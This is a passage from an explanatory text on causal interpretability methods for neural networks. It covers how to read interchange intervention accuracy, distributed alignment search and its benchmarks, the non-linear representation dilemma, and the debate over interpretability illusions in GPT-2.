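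Sweeping the size of the subspace can sometimes rule out size as the cause of a low IIA. The hypothesised algorithm for Geiger and colleagues' 16-unit network has two variables, each recording whether one pair of objects matches. In the second layer, IIA was 0.51 with one direction per variable, 0.54 with two and 0.57 with eight, where chance is 0.50. At eight directions each, the two variables fill the entire layer, so their subspaces could not have been made any larger. Since the same search scored 1.00 in the first layer, the second layer probably no longer represents the two comparisons separately.

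The fit also depends on the form of the search. In the first layer of these networks, a search restricted to blocks of neighbouring neurons scored at most 0.60, while DAS found a perfect fit.

Too little training is easy to overlook because the search always returns some directions. If IIA is still rising on both training and validation pairs when the search ends, the search needs more steps. If training IIA has levelled off well above validation IIA, more steps won't help, but more varied pairs might.

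### Training budgets in a public benchmark

Unequal budgets can make one method look better than another. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding the variables of an algorithm in several language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers submit a trained map and the coordinates that should hold the variable, and the organisers measure IIA on private test data. For one task, the test data include names absent from the public sets. Training sets range from 110 examples for the questions about colours to 100,000 for facts about cities.

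Muratore and Mathis compared the benchmark's published DAS scores with their own method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI). PSI learns a subspace much as DAS does, but it doesn't need an algorithm to compute the counterfactual answers. The researcher lists the possible answers, and the network's probabilities for them on the source question become the target for the base question. If the fourth option is the most probable on the source, for example, patching should make the fourth option the most probable on the base. This works for any pair of prompts, so PSI doesn't need prepared pairs.

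The table shows IIA in percent for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Random subspace | DAS, published | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, colour questions | 33 | 77 | 76 |
| Position of the right option, science questions | 33 | 76 | 71 |
| Letter of the answer, science questions | 18 | 88 | 95 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 26 | 31 | 38 |
| Continent of a city | 61 | 75 | 68 |

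DAS scores 77 on the colour questions and 75 on continents, but it covers 66 percent of the distance from the random subspaces' score to 100 on colour and only 36 percent on continents. Random subspaces score high on continents because half of the test pairs are about some other attribute of the city, and for those pairs the right outcome is no change.

PSI does better than DAS on some variables, but DAS had been trained with fewer updates and only on the benchmark's prepared pairs. In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis reported retraining DAS with the same number of updates and training examples as PSI. They tested the position variable in the colour questions at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 16 directions and 768 updates. DAS averaged 91.7 percent over three runs, and three variants of PSI scored between 89.0 and 92.0. Each of the 122 test pairs accounts for 0.8 points, so the methods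 performed about equally well.

This comparison covers one variable at one site, so it doesn't prove that the gap on the science questions would also close. But it does mean that we can't attribute the published gaps to the method alone.

In the same study, a wider variety of sources helped much more for this variable than careful pairing of sources with bases. With the network's own probabilities as targets, a search that used the benchmark's list of sources scored 89.9 percent, and shuffling which source went with which base made almost no difference. When the sources came from the same 108 prompts that served as bases, the score fell to 84.2 percent with the same number of updates.

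### What an average hides

The retrained DAS scored an average of 91.7 percent across three kinds of test pair. It succeeded on all the pairs that differed only in the position of the right answer, 89.5 percent of those that differed only in their labels, and 85.6 percent of those that differed in both. Testing only on the first kind would have made the fit look perfect.

Average IIA can hide large differences between pairs of inputs. Suppose that interventions always succeed within each of two equally large groups of inputs and always fail between the groups. Half of all pairs then succeed, so IIA is 0.50. A subspace that succeeds on a random half of all pairs gets the same score. The hypothesis in the first case is right within each group but lacks whatever distinguishes the groups. Random successes give little indication of how to improve a hypothesis.

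Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a method from May 2026, look for such groups (this is a different Li from the Othello study). The method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate subspace with DAS or another method.
3. Draw a graph with one point for each input. Connect two points if exchanging the variable gives the predicted output in both directions. Then search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98 percent of the possible connections exist, and set it aside as a bucket.
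4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and measure IIA on new inputs that it puts in the same bucket.

The last step matters because the search in step 3 picks inputs whose exchanges succeeded. IIA within the bucket is therefore guaranteed to be high on those inputs, and it doesn't indicate what IIA would be on others.

The first test used a small GPT-2 model trained to compute "(A and B) or C" from three conditions, each true half the time. The starting hypothesis had a single variable for the final answer. At a site in the seventh layer, IIA was about 0.78, which was too high to reject the hypothesis outright but too low to accept it. The method then split the inputs into two buckets. In one, "A and B" was always false, so the answer depended only on C. In the other, "A and B" was always true.

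This split explains the score. If the subspace holds only C, exchanging it fails when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between base and source. C is false with probability 0.5, and "A and B" differs with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, so about 19 percent of exchanges fail and IIA should be 0.81, close to the measured value. After adding "A and B" as a separate variable, the team found a site that fitted it almost perfectly. Repeating the procedure at an earlier site separated A from B. The result also favoured the original formula over "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers.

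The second test used a task in which a model reads ten statements, such as who filled a cup with which drink, and then answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. The team copied the whole activation. Only 24 percent of input pairs were connected. The large bucket contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one. IIA on new inputs in this bucket was 90 percent with a classifier that used only the position. It rose to 98 percent with a classifier based on features from a sparse autoencoder, so position in the list doesn't fully determine where the hypothesis holds.

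For the third result, Li and colleagues examined a subspace for the language spoken in a city, which a variant of DAS had learned in Llama-3.1-8B. Its overall IIA was 14.3 percent, but it reached about 98 percent in one bucket of English-speaking cities and in another of Spanish-speaking cities. When both cities have the same language, the hypothesis predicts no change, so a subspace that did nothing would also pass. The high scores therefore show only that the intervention is harmless within those buckets, and Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

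A strict scoring rule can hide partial success too. For the carry in addition, MIB counts an intervention as successful only if the model writes the exact predicted sum. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a PSI subspace scored 46.3 percent by this rule. The score was 71.3 percent when Muratore and Mathis counted an intervention as successful whenever the model ranked the sum with the predicted carry above the sum with the other carry. The subspace often moved the carry in the right direction, but the model then wrote a number that matched neither sum.

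### A badly trained search or a wrong hypothesis

A low IIA can come from a poor search, a wrong hypothesis or the network's mistakes. The table lists results that help distinguish these causes.

| Result | Most likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| High IIA on training pairs, low on new ones | The search memorised | More varied prompts, or a smaller k |
| Low on both, but rising with k or more training | The search is unfinished | Continue until the score levels off |
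| Low for every k and starting point, while another algorithm fits the same site | The hypothesis is wrong at this site | Another site, then another algorithm |
| High within groups of inputs, low between them | The hypothesis lacks a variable | Add whatever distinguishes the groups |
| Low mainly where the network answers wrongly | The algorithm describes the task, not the network's errors | Use the network's own answers as labels |

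Rival algorithms are the most useful comparison because they test the search as well as the hypothesis. In the first layer of their 16-unit network, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm that compares both pairs of objects, but at best 0.52 for one that stores the identity of the first object. Both algorithms solve the task perfectly, and the team gave both searches the same amount of training. Since the search worked for the first algorithm at that site, the low score counts against the second.

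Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms for the price task:

| Algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Checks both prices | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Computes the midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Stores the two prices as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca's own accuracy was 0.85, so the first two algorithms fit about as well as could be expected. The other two scored 0.70 and 0.72, only 0.10 to 0.12 above a random rotation. Those scores might have looked like partial support without the better-fitting algorithms and the random rotation for comparison. The first two algorithms are compatible, because the second includes the first's variable. The second's slightly lower score may only mean that two variables are harder to fit at once.

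The network's errors also limit the score. On 1,000 price questions that Alpaca answered wrongly, the highest IIA for the algorithm with both variables was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on questions it answered correctly. The scores on the two sets followed a similar pattern across sites, so the model probably used the same variables on both and went wrong somewhere else. Restricting the search to questions the model answered correctly avoids this limit but leaves the errors unexplained.

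Muratore and Mathis kept the model's errors in the training data and changed the labels to the model's own probabilities. They trained subspaces on 2,241 science questions, of which Gemma-2-2B answered about 80 percent correctly, and then tested them on pairs whose source question the model got wrong. Patching transferred the model's actual answer in 72.1 percent of these pairs when the training labels were the correct answers, and in 85.9 percent when they were the model's probabilities. When the model gets a question wrong, its activation holds the wrong answer, so the correct answer mislabels that activation.

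Even if the score is still low after all these checks, that does not prove that the network lacks the variable. According to Wu and colleagues, the network might store the variable in a highly non-linear form that no rotation can isolate, or it might follow an algorithm that nobody has thought to test.

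## Deciding how flexible the map from network to algorithm may be

A rotation can isolate a variable only if the network stores it along directions of its own. To find variables stored in other ways, a researcher can replace the rotation in DAS with a more flexible alignment map φ. The patched activation is then

h′ = φ⁻¹[mix(φ(h_base), φ(h_source))]

where "mix" takes the coordinates assigned to the variable from the source and all the others from the base. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, requires φ to be invertible but not linear. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect score is no evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

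### What the theorem assumes

Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. According to the theorem, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 1.00. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and digital images.
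2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a randomly initialised transformer, ignoring rounding.
3. At every layer and for every possible output, some activation makes the later layers give that output. A language model with a narrow last layer could in theory have tokens that it can never rank first, but this seems rare in practice.
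4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

Most of these hold, at least approximately, for the networks researchers study. They also place almost no limit on the algorithm, which can have nothing in common with the network's computation except its final answers.

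### A lookup table as the map

To see how the proof works, suppose the task is to say whether two facts, p and q, are both true. At the layer of interest, the activation has two numbers. The first holds the answer, and the later layers output "yes" if it is above zero. The second is a serial number for the input, which the later layers ignore. The hypothesised algorithm is wrong because it stores p at this layer and combines it with q afterwards, but the network has already combined them.

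The map φ replaces each activation with a code:

| Input (p, q) | Activation | Network's answer | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | No | (10, 10) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 2) | No | (20, 20) |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 3) | No | (30, 30) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 4) | Yes | (40, 40) |

The first number of the code is supposed to stand for p. To exchange p, we take the first number from the source's code and the second from the base's. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the mixed code is (30, 20). The algorithm has p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it predicts "yes".

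No input produces the code (30, 20), so we are free to decide which activation φ⁻¹ returns for it. We look up the answer that the algorithm predicts and pick any unused activation that makes the network give that answer:

| Base | Source | Mixed code | Algorithm's prediction | Activation we assign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (30, 20) | Yes | (1, 5) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (40, 20) | Yes | (1, 6) |
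| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (30, 40) | Yes | (1, 7) |
| Nine other pairs of different inputs | | | No | (−1, 8) to (−1, 16) |

If base and source are the same input, the code doesn't change and the network gives its usual, correct answer. All 16 pairs therefore match the algorithm's predictions. No rotation can achieve this, because the activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) differ by 1 in the serial number and not at all in the first number. Copying along a single direction can then raise the first number by at most 0.5, from −1 to −0.5, and the answer stays "no". The best rotation gets 14 of the 16 pairs right.

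The general proof builds such a table for each layer in turn. The inputs may be infinite in number but are countable, so there are enough real numbers to give every activation a code that is unique in each coordinate. Any mixture of the codes for two different inputs is then a new code. A small enough change to an activation leaves the top answer the same, so uncountably many activations produce each possible output, and the table never runs out of unused ones.

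Filling in the table requires knowing the algorithm's prediction for every mixture and what the later layers do with every activation. The map therefore does the computation that is then attributed to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The table also has no entry for a fifth input, and the theorem doesn't show that such a map could be learned from a limited sample or that a learned one would work on new inputs.

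The construction also suggests why a network can score well without being able to do the task. The network's own answer affects the score only when base and source are the same input. For every other pair, the map determines the activation, so a network that gets every question wrong could still have a high IIA on those pairs.

### Small networks

To see whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiments with two pairs of objects, on networks with three layers of 16 units. They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

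Their non-linear map was a reversible network. Each of its layers splits the vector into two halves, x and y, and computes

x′ = x + F(y), y′ = y + G(x′)

where F and G are small neural networks. One can undo the step exactly by subtracting G(x′) from y′ to get y, and then F(y) from x′ to get x. The map is therefore invertible however complicated F and G are, and more layers or more hidden units make it more flexible.

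The table compares the three kinds of map for two algorithms, one that computes both equalities separately and one that computes only the equality of the first pair.

| Map | Where it looks for the variable | Result on trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | In separate neurons | Generally the lowest IIA |
| Rotation | Along separate directions | IIA falls substantially in the third layer |
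| Reversible network, 10 layers | In any form the map can express | Close to perfect in every layer |

A researcher using rotations would conclude that the network keeps the equalities separate in its early layers and merges them later, but this difference between layers disappears when the map is a reversible network. We can't determine from the scores alone whether the deeper layers hold the equalities in a non-linear form or the map is reconstructing them from what is left of the input.

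Results on untrained networks make reconstruction more plausible. In the best of five runs, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80 percent on the first layer of a network with random weights, where guessing gives 50 percent. Simpler maps gradually caught up as the network trained. In the original DAS study, by contrast, rotations had stayed at chance on small untrained networks.

A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute "(E₁ and E₂) or (E₂ and E₃)", where E₁, E₂ and E₃ each represent whether the two objects in a pair are equal. One algorithm stores the values of "E₁ and E₂" and "E₂ and E₃", and requires at least one to be true. The other stores the values of E₂ and "E₁ or E₃", and requires both to be true. The two algorithms give the same answer for every input, but they predict different results for interventions.

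Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, the first on the first algorithm and the second on the other, so that exchanging fixed groups of neurons in the second layer had the effects that the network's algorithm predicts. They then froze both networks and searched each for both algorithms. In that layer, identity maps and rotations gave a nearly perfect IIA for the algorithm that the network had learned. For the other algorithm, IIA was only about 0.75 in the first network and about 0.65 in the second. With the reversible network as the map, the gap nearly disappeared in the first network, and both algorithms fitted the second perfectly.

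This is the clearest evidence that a flexible map can hide the difference between a right and a wrong hypothesis. It doesn't show that rotations are the right choice of map in general, because the training was designed to place the variables in separate neurons, where a simple map was bound to find them.

### Language models that cannot do the task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a common test for language models. The input might introduce two friends, Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tested has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. It then outputs the other name.

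They used four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and exchanged half of the transformed coordinates at the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task, but the reversible network found a perfect alignment in the untrained versions of all four. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained versions of the two smaller models, which can't do the task. Accuracy may be lower there because small models' activations become very similar late in training, which makes it harder for the map to distinguish inputs.

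The alignments were not always easy to find. In one run on the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly. Someone who had stopped at 5,000 steps would have reported that no alignment existed. Even the complex map failed on one of five versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds, although that version had learned the task. The search was probably poorly tuned.

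The map's complexity mattered most when the team tracked Pythia-410M through training. The model began to solve the task around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA during the model's training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only after some training |
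| Rotation | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy, and comes close to perfect only at the end |

The rotation's score is the most informative of the four because it depends on whether the model has learned the task. But its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that even a rotation may itself learn part of the task.

### New names

The test sentences in these experiments had not appeared in training, but the names in them had. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment in the untrained Pythia-410M, even with a complex map. In the trained model, the reversible network still reached a perfect IIA, and the rotation's IIA was reasonably high.

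A plausible explanation is that an untrained model has no mechanism for copying a name from earlier in the sentence. The map then has to learn separately, for each name, which activations make that random network output it, which it can't do for names it has never seen. In the trained model, the later layers can output the name, so the map only has to change which of the two names they output.

Using different names for training and testing therefore exposes the false alignment in the untrained model, just as splitting by word exposes a probe that has memorised its training words. But the test covered only one model size and one layer. New inputs don't always expose a false alignment, because a map that has learned a general rule, such as how to compare two objects, will pass a test on new objects. In the small networks, the objects were random vectors, so practically every test input was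 new, yet the reversible network still scored over 80 percent on an untrained network and fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly.

### A map that was too weak

Even the flexible map did not work for one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in a single later step. On the networks trained to compare pairs of objects, its IIA stayed near 50 percent with the identity map, the rotation and the reversible network. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the theorem's assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why the IIA was so low.

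They first checked whether the activations had lost the identity of the object. No two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same activation, and this held in ten repetitions, so the activations still contained the information, at least in principle.

Next they looked at IIA on the training data. With the full 1.28 million training interventions, it was no higher than 0.55, so the map was underfitting. With only 1,000 interventions, which the map was able to memorise, it was over 0.99.

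The distances between activations suggest why. The team compared pairs of inputs that had the same values for both equalities with pairs that did not. For the raw inputs, the closest pairs with the same values were 0.085 apart and the closest pairs with different values were 0.16 apart, about twice as far. In the third layer, these distances were about 0.0003 and 0.015, a ratio of about 45. The network had squeezed together inputs that it could treat alike, so the map would have had to magnify tiny differences to recover which object came first.

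The low score is therefore weak evidence that the identity is absent, but it does suggest that the network no longer holds the identity in an easily usable form. If that is what a researcher wants to know, the map's limited power was an advantage, because a more powerful map might have found this algorithm too.

### Which limits to impose

The most common limit is to require the map to be linear. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Llama model, still uses DAS with a small set of orthogonal directions, for example. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list successful uses of linear methods for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks. They also mention a rationale from neuroscience, where researchers often assume that later parts of a system can easily read linearly decodable information. As of August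 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to store a causal variable non-linearly.

Csordás and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. They trained the networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. When a symbol occurred at two positions, both copies lay along the same line, so no linear subspace could hold one position alone.

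A researcher who assumes linearity also can't test it. If the search allows only rotations, a variable stored nonlinearly looks the same as a missing one. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect that the particular variable is stored linearly, and accept that researchers have to choose case by case. They find the close match between the rotation's IIA and Pythia's learning suggestive, but say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

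Linear maps can also be too flexible. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, prove that an invertible linear map can align a network with an algorithm that links two unrelated properties, if the activations are well enough separated. The map turns a difference in one property towards a direction that controls the output, and magnifies it if necessary. A rotation can't magnify, but they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. One could also limit the size of a linear map directly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations with linear maps that can't lengthen any vector.

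Another approach is to try maps of increasing complexity and report the IIA of each. On Pythia-410M, the depth of the reversible network needed for a perfect IIA fell as the model learned the task, a change that the highest score alone would not show. Researchers disagreed over the same trade-off when debating how powerful a probe may be, and Sutter and colleagues point out that they never agreed on a rule. There is no obvious reason to accept an alignment that needs two layers and reject one that needs four. Testing the map on untrained copies of the network sets at least a practical limit. If it aligns the algorithm with those copies on the same test, a high score on the trained network is weak evidence for the algorithm.

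Geiger and colleagues approach the problem through the purpose of an explanation. They compare it with an old philosophical puzzle raised by Putnam and Searle, who argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues hold that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps we allow, because the map determines what it means to set a variable inside the network. In the lookup table, "setting p to true" means replacing one activation with another that we picked by hand for that pair of inputs. They argue that the question is best studied through generalisation and prediction.

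It is better to choose a map that predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to, such as those with new names, new sentence forms or a second variable changed at the same time. The small-network results show that these tests also need a rival algorithm for comparison. If the same kind of map fits two algorithms equally well on new data, even though the algorithms predict different effects, the map's score is not a reason to prefer either algorithm.

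The carry in two-digit addition shows why researchers can't always avoid flexible maps. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 percent of these sums right, yet searches with rotations have failed to find a variable for the carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues advise trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, then checking whether the apparent variable works through a pathway the model uses.

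## Checking for pathways the network does not normally use

A direction learned by a causal search can change the output as intended, even on new inputs, but do so through a part of the activation that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and showed how it arises in a network small enough to work through by hand.

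### A patch worked by hand

The network has one input x, three hidden neurons and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input, x. The first neuron varies with x but does not affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second neuron would affect the output if it were active, but it is zero for every input, so they call it dormant. Only the third neuron carries x to the output.

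Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now patch along the direction a = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons and leaves out the third:

1. The source activation has the value 5/√2 along a and the base activation has 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
2. Adding 4/√2 times a to the base activation means adding (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
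3. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output is what we would expect if x had changed to 5, but the third neuron still holds 1. Patching along this direction changed the dormant neuron by half of the difference in the disconnected neuron. Patching either of these neurons alone would not have changed the output.

Training a search on the output does not penalize such directions. For a direction (cos α, sin α, 0), the output changes by 8 cos α sin α, which reaches its maximum of 4 at 45 degrees, where the first two neurons have equal weight. IIA is the same for a and for the third neuron, since both produce the predicted output for every pair.

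### The same effect in GPT-2

The MLP layers in a language model have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer turns the 768 numbers it reads at a token into a hidden activation of 3,072 numbers. It then multiplies this activation by an output matrix and adds the resulting 768 numbers to the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions therefore have no effect on the layer's output. They form the null space of the output matrix, and the dimensions at right angles to them form its row space.

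Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues also used. In one example, the prompt introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) had already traced how the model arrives at this answer. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and three heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

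The team used DAS to search that MLP's hidden activation for a direction corresponding to the order of the names, and did the same in the residual stream just after it. They tested both directions on sentences with a new template and new names, objects and places, so neither direction was fitted only to its training sentences.

The main score is the percentage by which a patch lowers the logit difference, which is the log odds of the right name over the repeated one. At 100 percent, the two names are on average equally likely, and a negative score means the model became more confident in the right name. The table also gives IIA, which here is the share of patches after which the model chose the repeated name.

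| Patched part | Fall in logit difference (%) | IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP, row-space part of that direction | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP, null-space part of that direction | 0 | 0.0 |
| MLP, whole hidden activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream, part read by the three copying heads | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |

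The figure of 46.7 percent shows that intervening along the learned direction in the layer 8 MLP can change the model's answer. It does not establish that the MLP holds the order of the names or normally helps to determine the answer. Copying the MLP's entire hidden activation, which includes everything along that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the original answer.

Makelov and colleagues propose two checks for such cases. One is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again along the rest. In the MLP, this cut the effect from 46.7 to 13.5 percent, while in the residual stream it barely mattered. (No direction in the residual stream is ignored by all the later layers, so the team removed the part that the three copying heads ignore.)

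The other check compares how much the two parts vary across inputs. In the MLP direction, the null-space part clearly separated sentences with different name orders, while the row-space part separated them much less. The parts had similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal weights that work best in the small network.

The problem also occurs with a larger subspace. Patching 100 learned directions in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62 percent. Patching the two parts of each direction separately, so that variation in one could no longer move the other, reduced it by only 17 percent. In the residual stream, separating the parts left the effect almost unchanged.

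The most informative experiment replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. The team searched for a direction in the random layer's hidden activation, patched it, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching the direction found in the real MLP. Success at this site is therefore weak evidence of what the layer learned, because it depends mainly on the layer's position between a component that writes the signal and another that reads it.

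Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLP layers between the two groups of heads. The output matrix can produce any vector in the residual stream, so some hidden direction must affect the signal. Differences between inputs also carry over from the residual stream to the hidden activation, and much of that variation remains in the output matrix's null space. A researcher who searched every one of these MLPs could therefore appear to find the concept in all of them.

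They also studied factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they searched for a direction that would, for example, make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Many directions worked, but they stopped working when the team removed their null-space part, and copying the whole MLP activation had little effect. The team proved that each such patch has the same effect as a small edit to the layer's output matrix. This may explain why Hase and colleagues (2023) could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

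### The reply from the developers of DAS

Several of the researchers who developed DAS responded within weeks. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and object to both the definition and the experiments.

In the small network, removing the disconnected part also weakens the third neuron's direction, which should pass. Because the output weights are (0, 2, 1), neither the first neuron nor changes along (0, −1, 2) affect the output, since 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The third neuron's direction (0, 0, 1) therefore has a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 1 to 5 along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect survives.

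That result depends on the length of the remainder, about 0.45. Wu and colleagues write that scaling it to length one would strengthen their point, but the patch then gives an output of 5 and the third neuron passes. The illusory direction also passes, because the row space of a network with a single output number is a line, so both directions have the same remainder after scaling. Without scaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as the third neuron. The test therefore can't correctly distinguish the two directions in a network with one output, with or without scaling. This objection is weaker for the MLP in GPT-2 Small, whose row space has 768 dimensions.

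Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that the variation in activations across inputs need not avoid directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a large null-space component. They agree that the MLP effect will be common, but regard it as an ordinary property of distributed representations.

They also consider the effect in GPT-2 too small for anyone to claim that the MLP holds the order of the names. The model gets 91.6 percent of the sentences right, but the MLP direction had an IIA of only 4.2 percent, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own search gave similar results, with an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP.

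The logit difference can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50 percent although nothing noticeable has changed. But GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing that difference by 46.7 percent lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, because four heads write the signal and none has to flip the answer alone. IIA is the better measure for a claim that the direction controls the answer, but it would not detect a real contribution of this size.

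Wu and colleagues add that comparing how much the two parts vary provides only correlational evidence. This is a fair criticism of that check alone, but the patching results in the table are causal evidence.

In the factual-recall experiment, each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it could overfit completely. It also fits a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", which any model that can produce the answer could be made to follow. These directions are therefore weak evidence about how often a properly trained search would mislead, a problem the name-order experiment avoids.

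### An artefact or a second description

The two teams agree on most of the measurements but disagree about what to call the result, partly because one can describe the same network in different ways. In the three-neuron network, patching from 1 to 5 along the direction a raises the output by 4, and patching along its counterpart b = (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. One could say that the first two neurons play no role, or that they contain two signals that cancel. In the second description, the patch along a breaks the cancellation because it changes only one of the signals.

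Makelov and colleagues point out that one can even rotate the axes so that a carries the input to the output, while one of the other two axes is disconnected and the other is dormant. Wu and colleagues instead use a, b and the third neuron as the axes. All three axes then carry x, and the output is x − x + x. They see this as a network with several correct descriptions, and would treat well-supported cases in language models as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2, a similar change of axes would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, even though a model's components seem to do different jobs. They also find it unlikely that every MLP on the route contains strong signals that happen to cancel, especially since random weights give the same effect.

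The answer depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The results for the whole MLP and for random weights are good evidence against the claim that GPT-2 normally uses this layer to track the order of names, but not against the claim that an intervention there can influence GPT-2's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, also treat the label as a matter of interpretation, and use whole-state patching to measure how much of an effect the network itself produces.

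To make such cases less likely, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers computed at a token has to pass through it. They also checked their residual direction against what the model's other components do. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the copying heads were most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Among the heads and MLPs they examined, only those known to send the signal wrote different values along their direction for different name orders.

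Another option is to choose subspaces without rewarding their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method for finding subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible. Its objective would not favor separating a from b in the small network, because the activation always has the same value along both.

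### Patched activations that never occur naturally

The patch in the small network produced the activation (3, 2, 1), which never occurs without patching, because the second neuron is zero for every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this problem more generally in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* and call it divergence. A patched activation diverges if it lies outside the range of activations that the network produces on its own.

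Divergence is hard to avoid even when a patch uses only natural values. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from a point at (r, 0) and the second from a point at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is √2 × r from the origin. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that avoid this problem are boxes aligned with the patched coordinates.

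They then measured divergence for three methods in language models: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS. They used earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one set of points has to move on average to match another. For all three methods, the patched activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The team stresses that this does not invalidate the methods or their findings.

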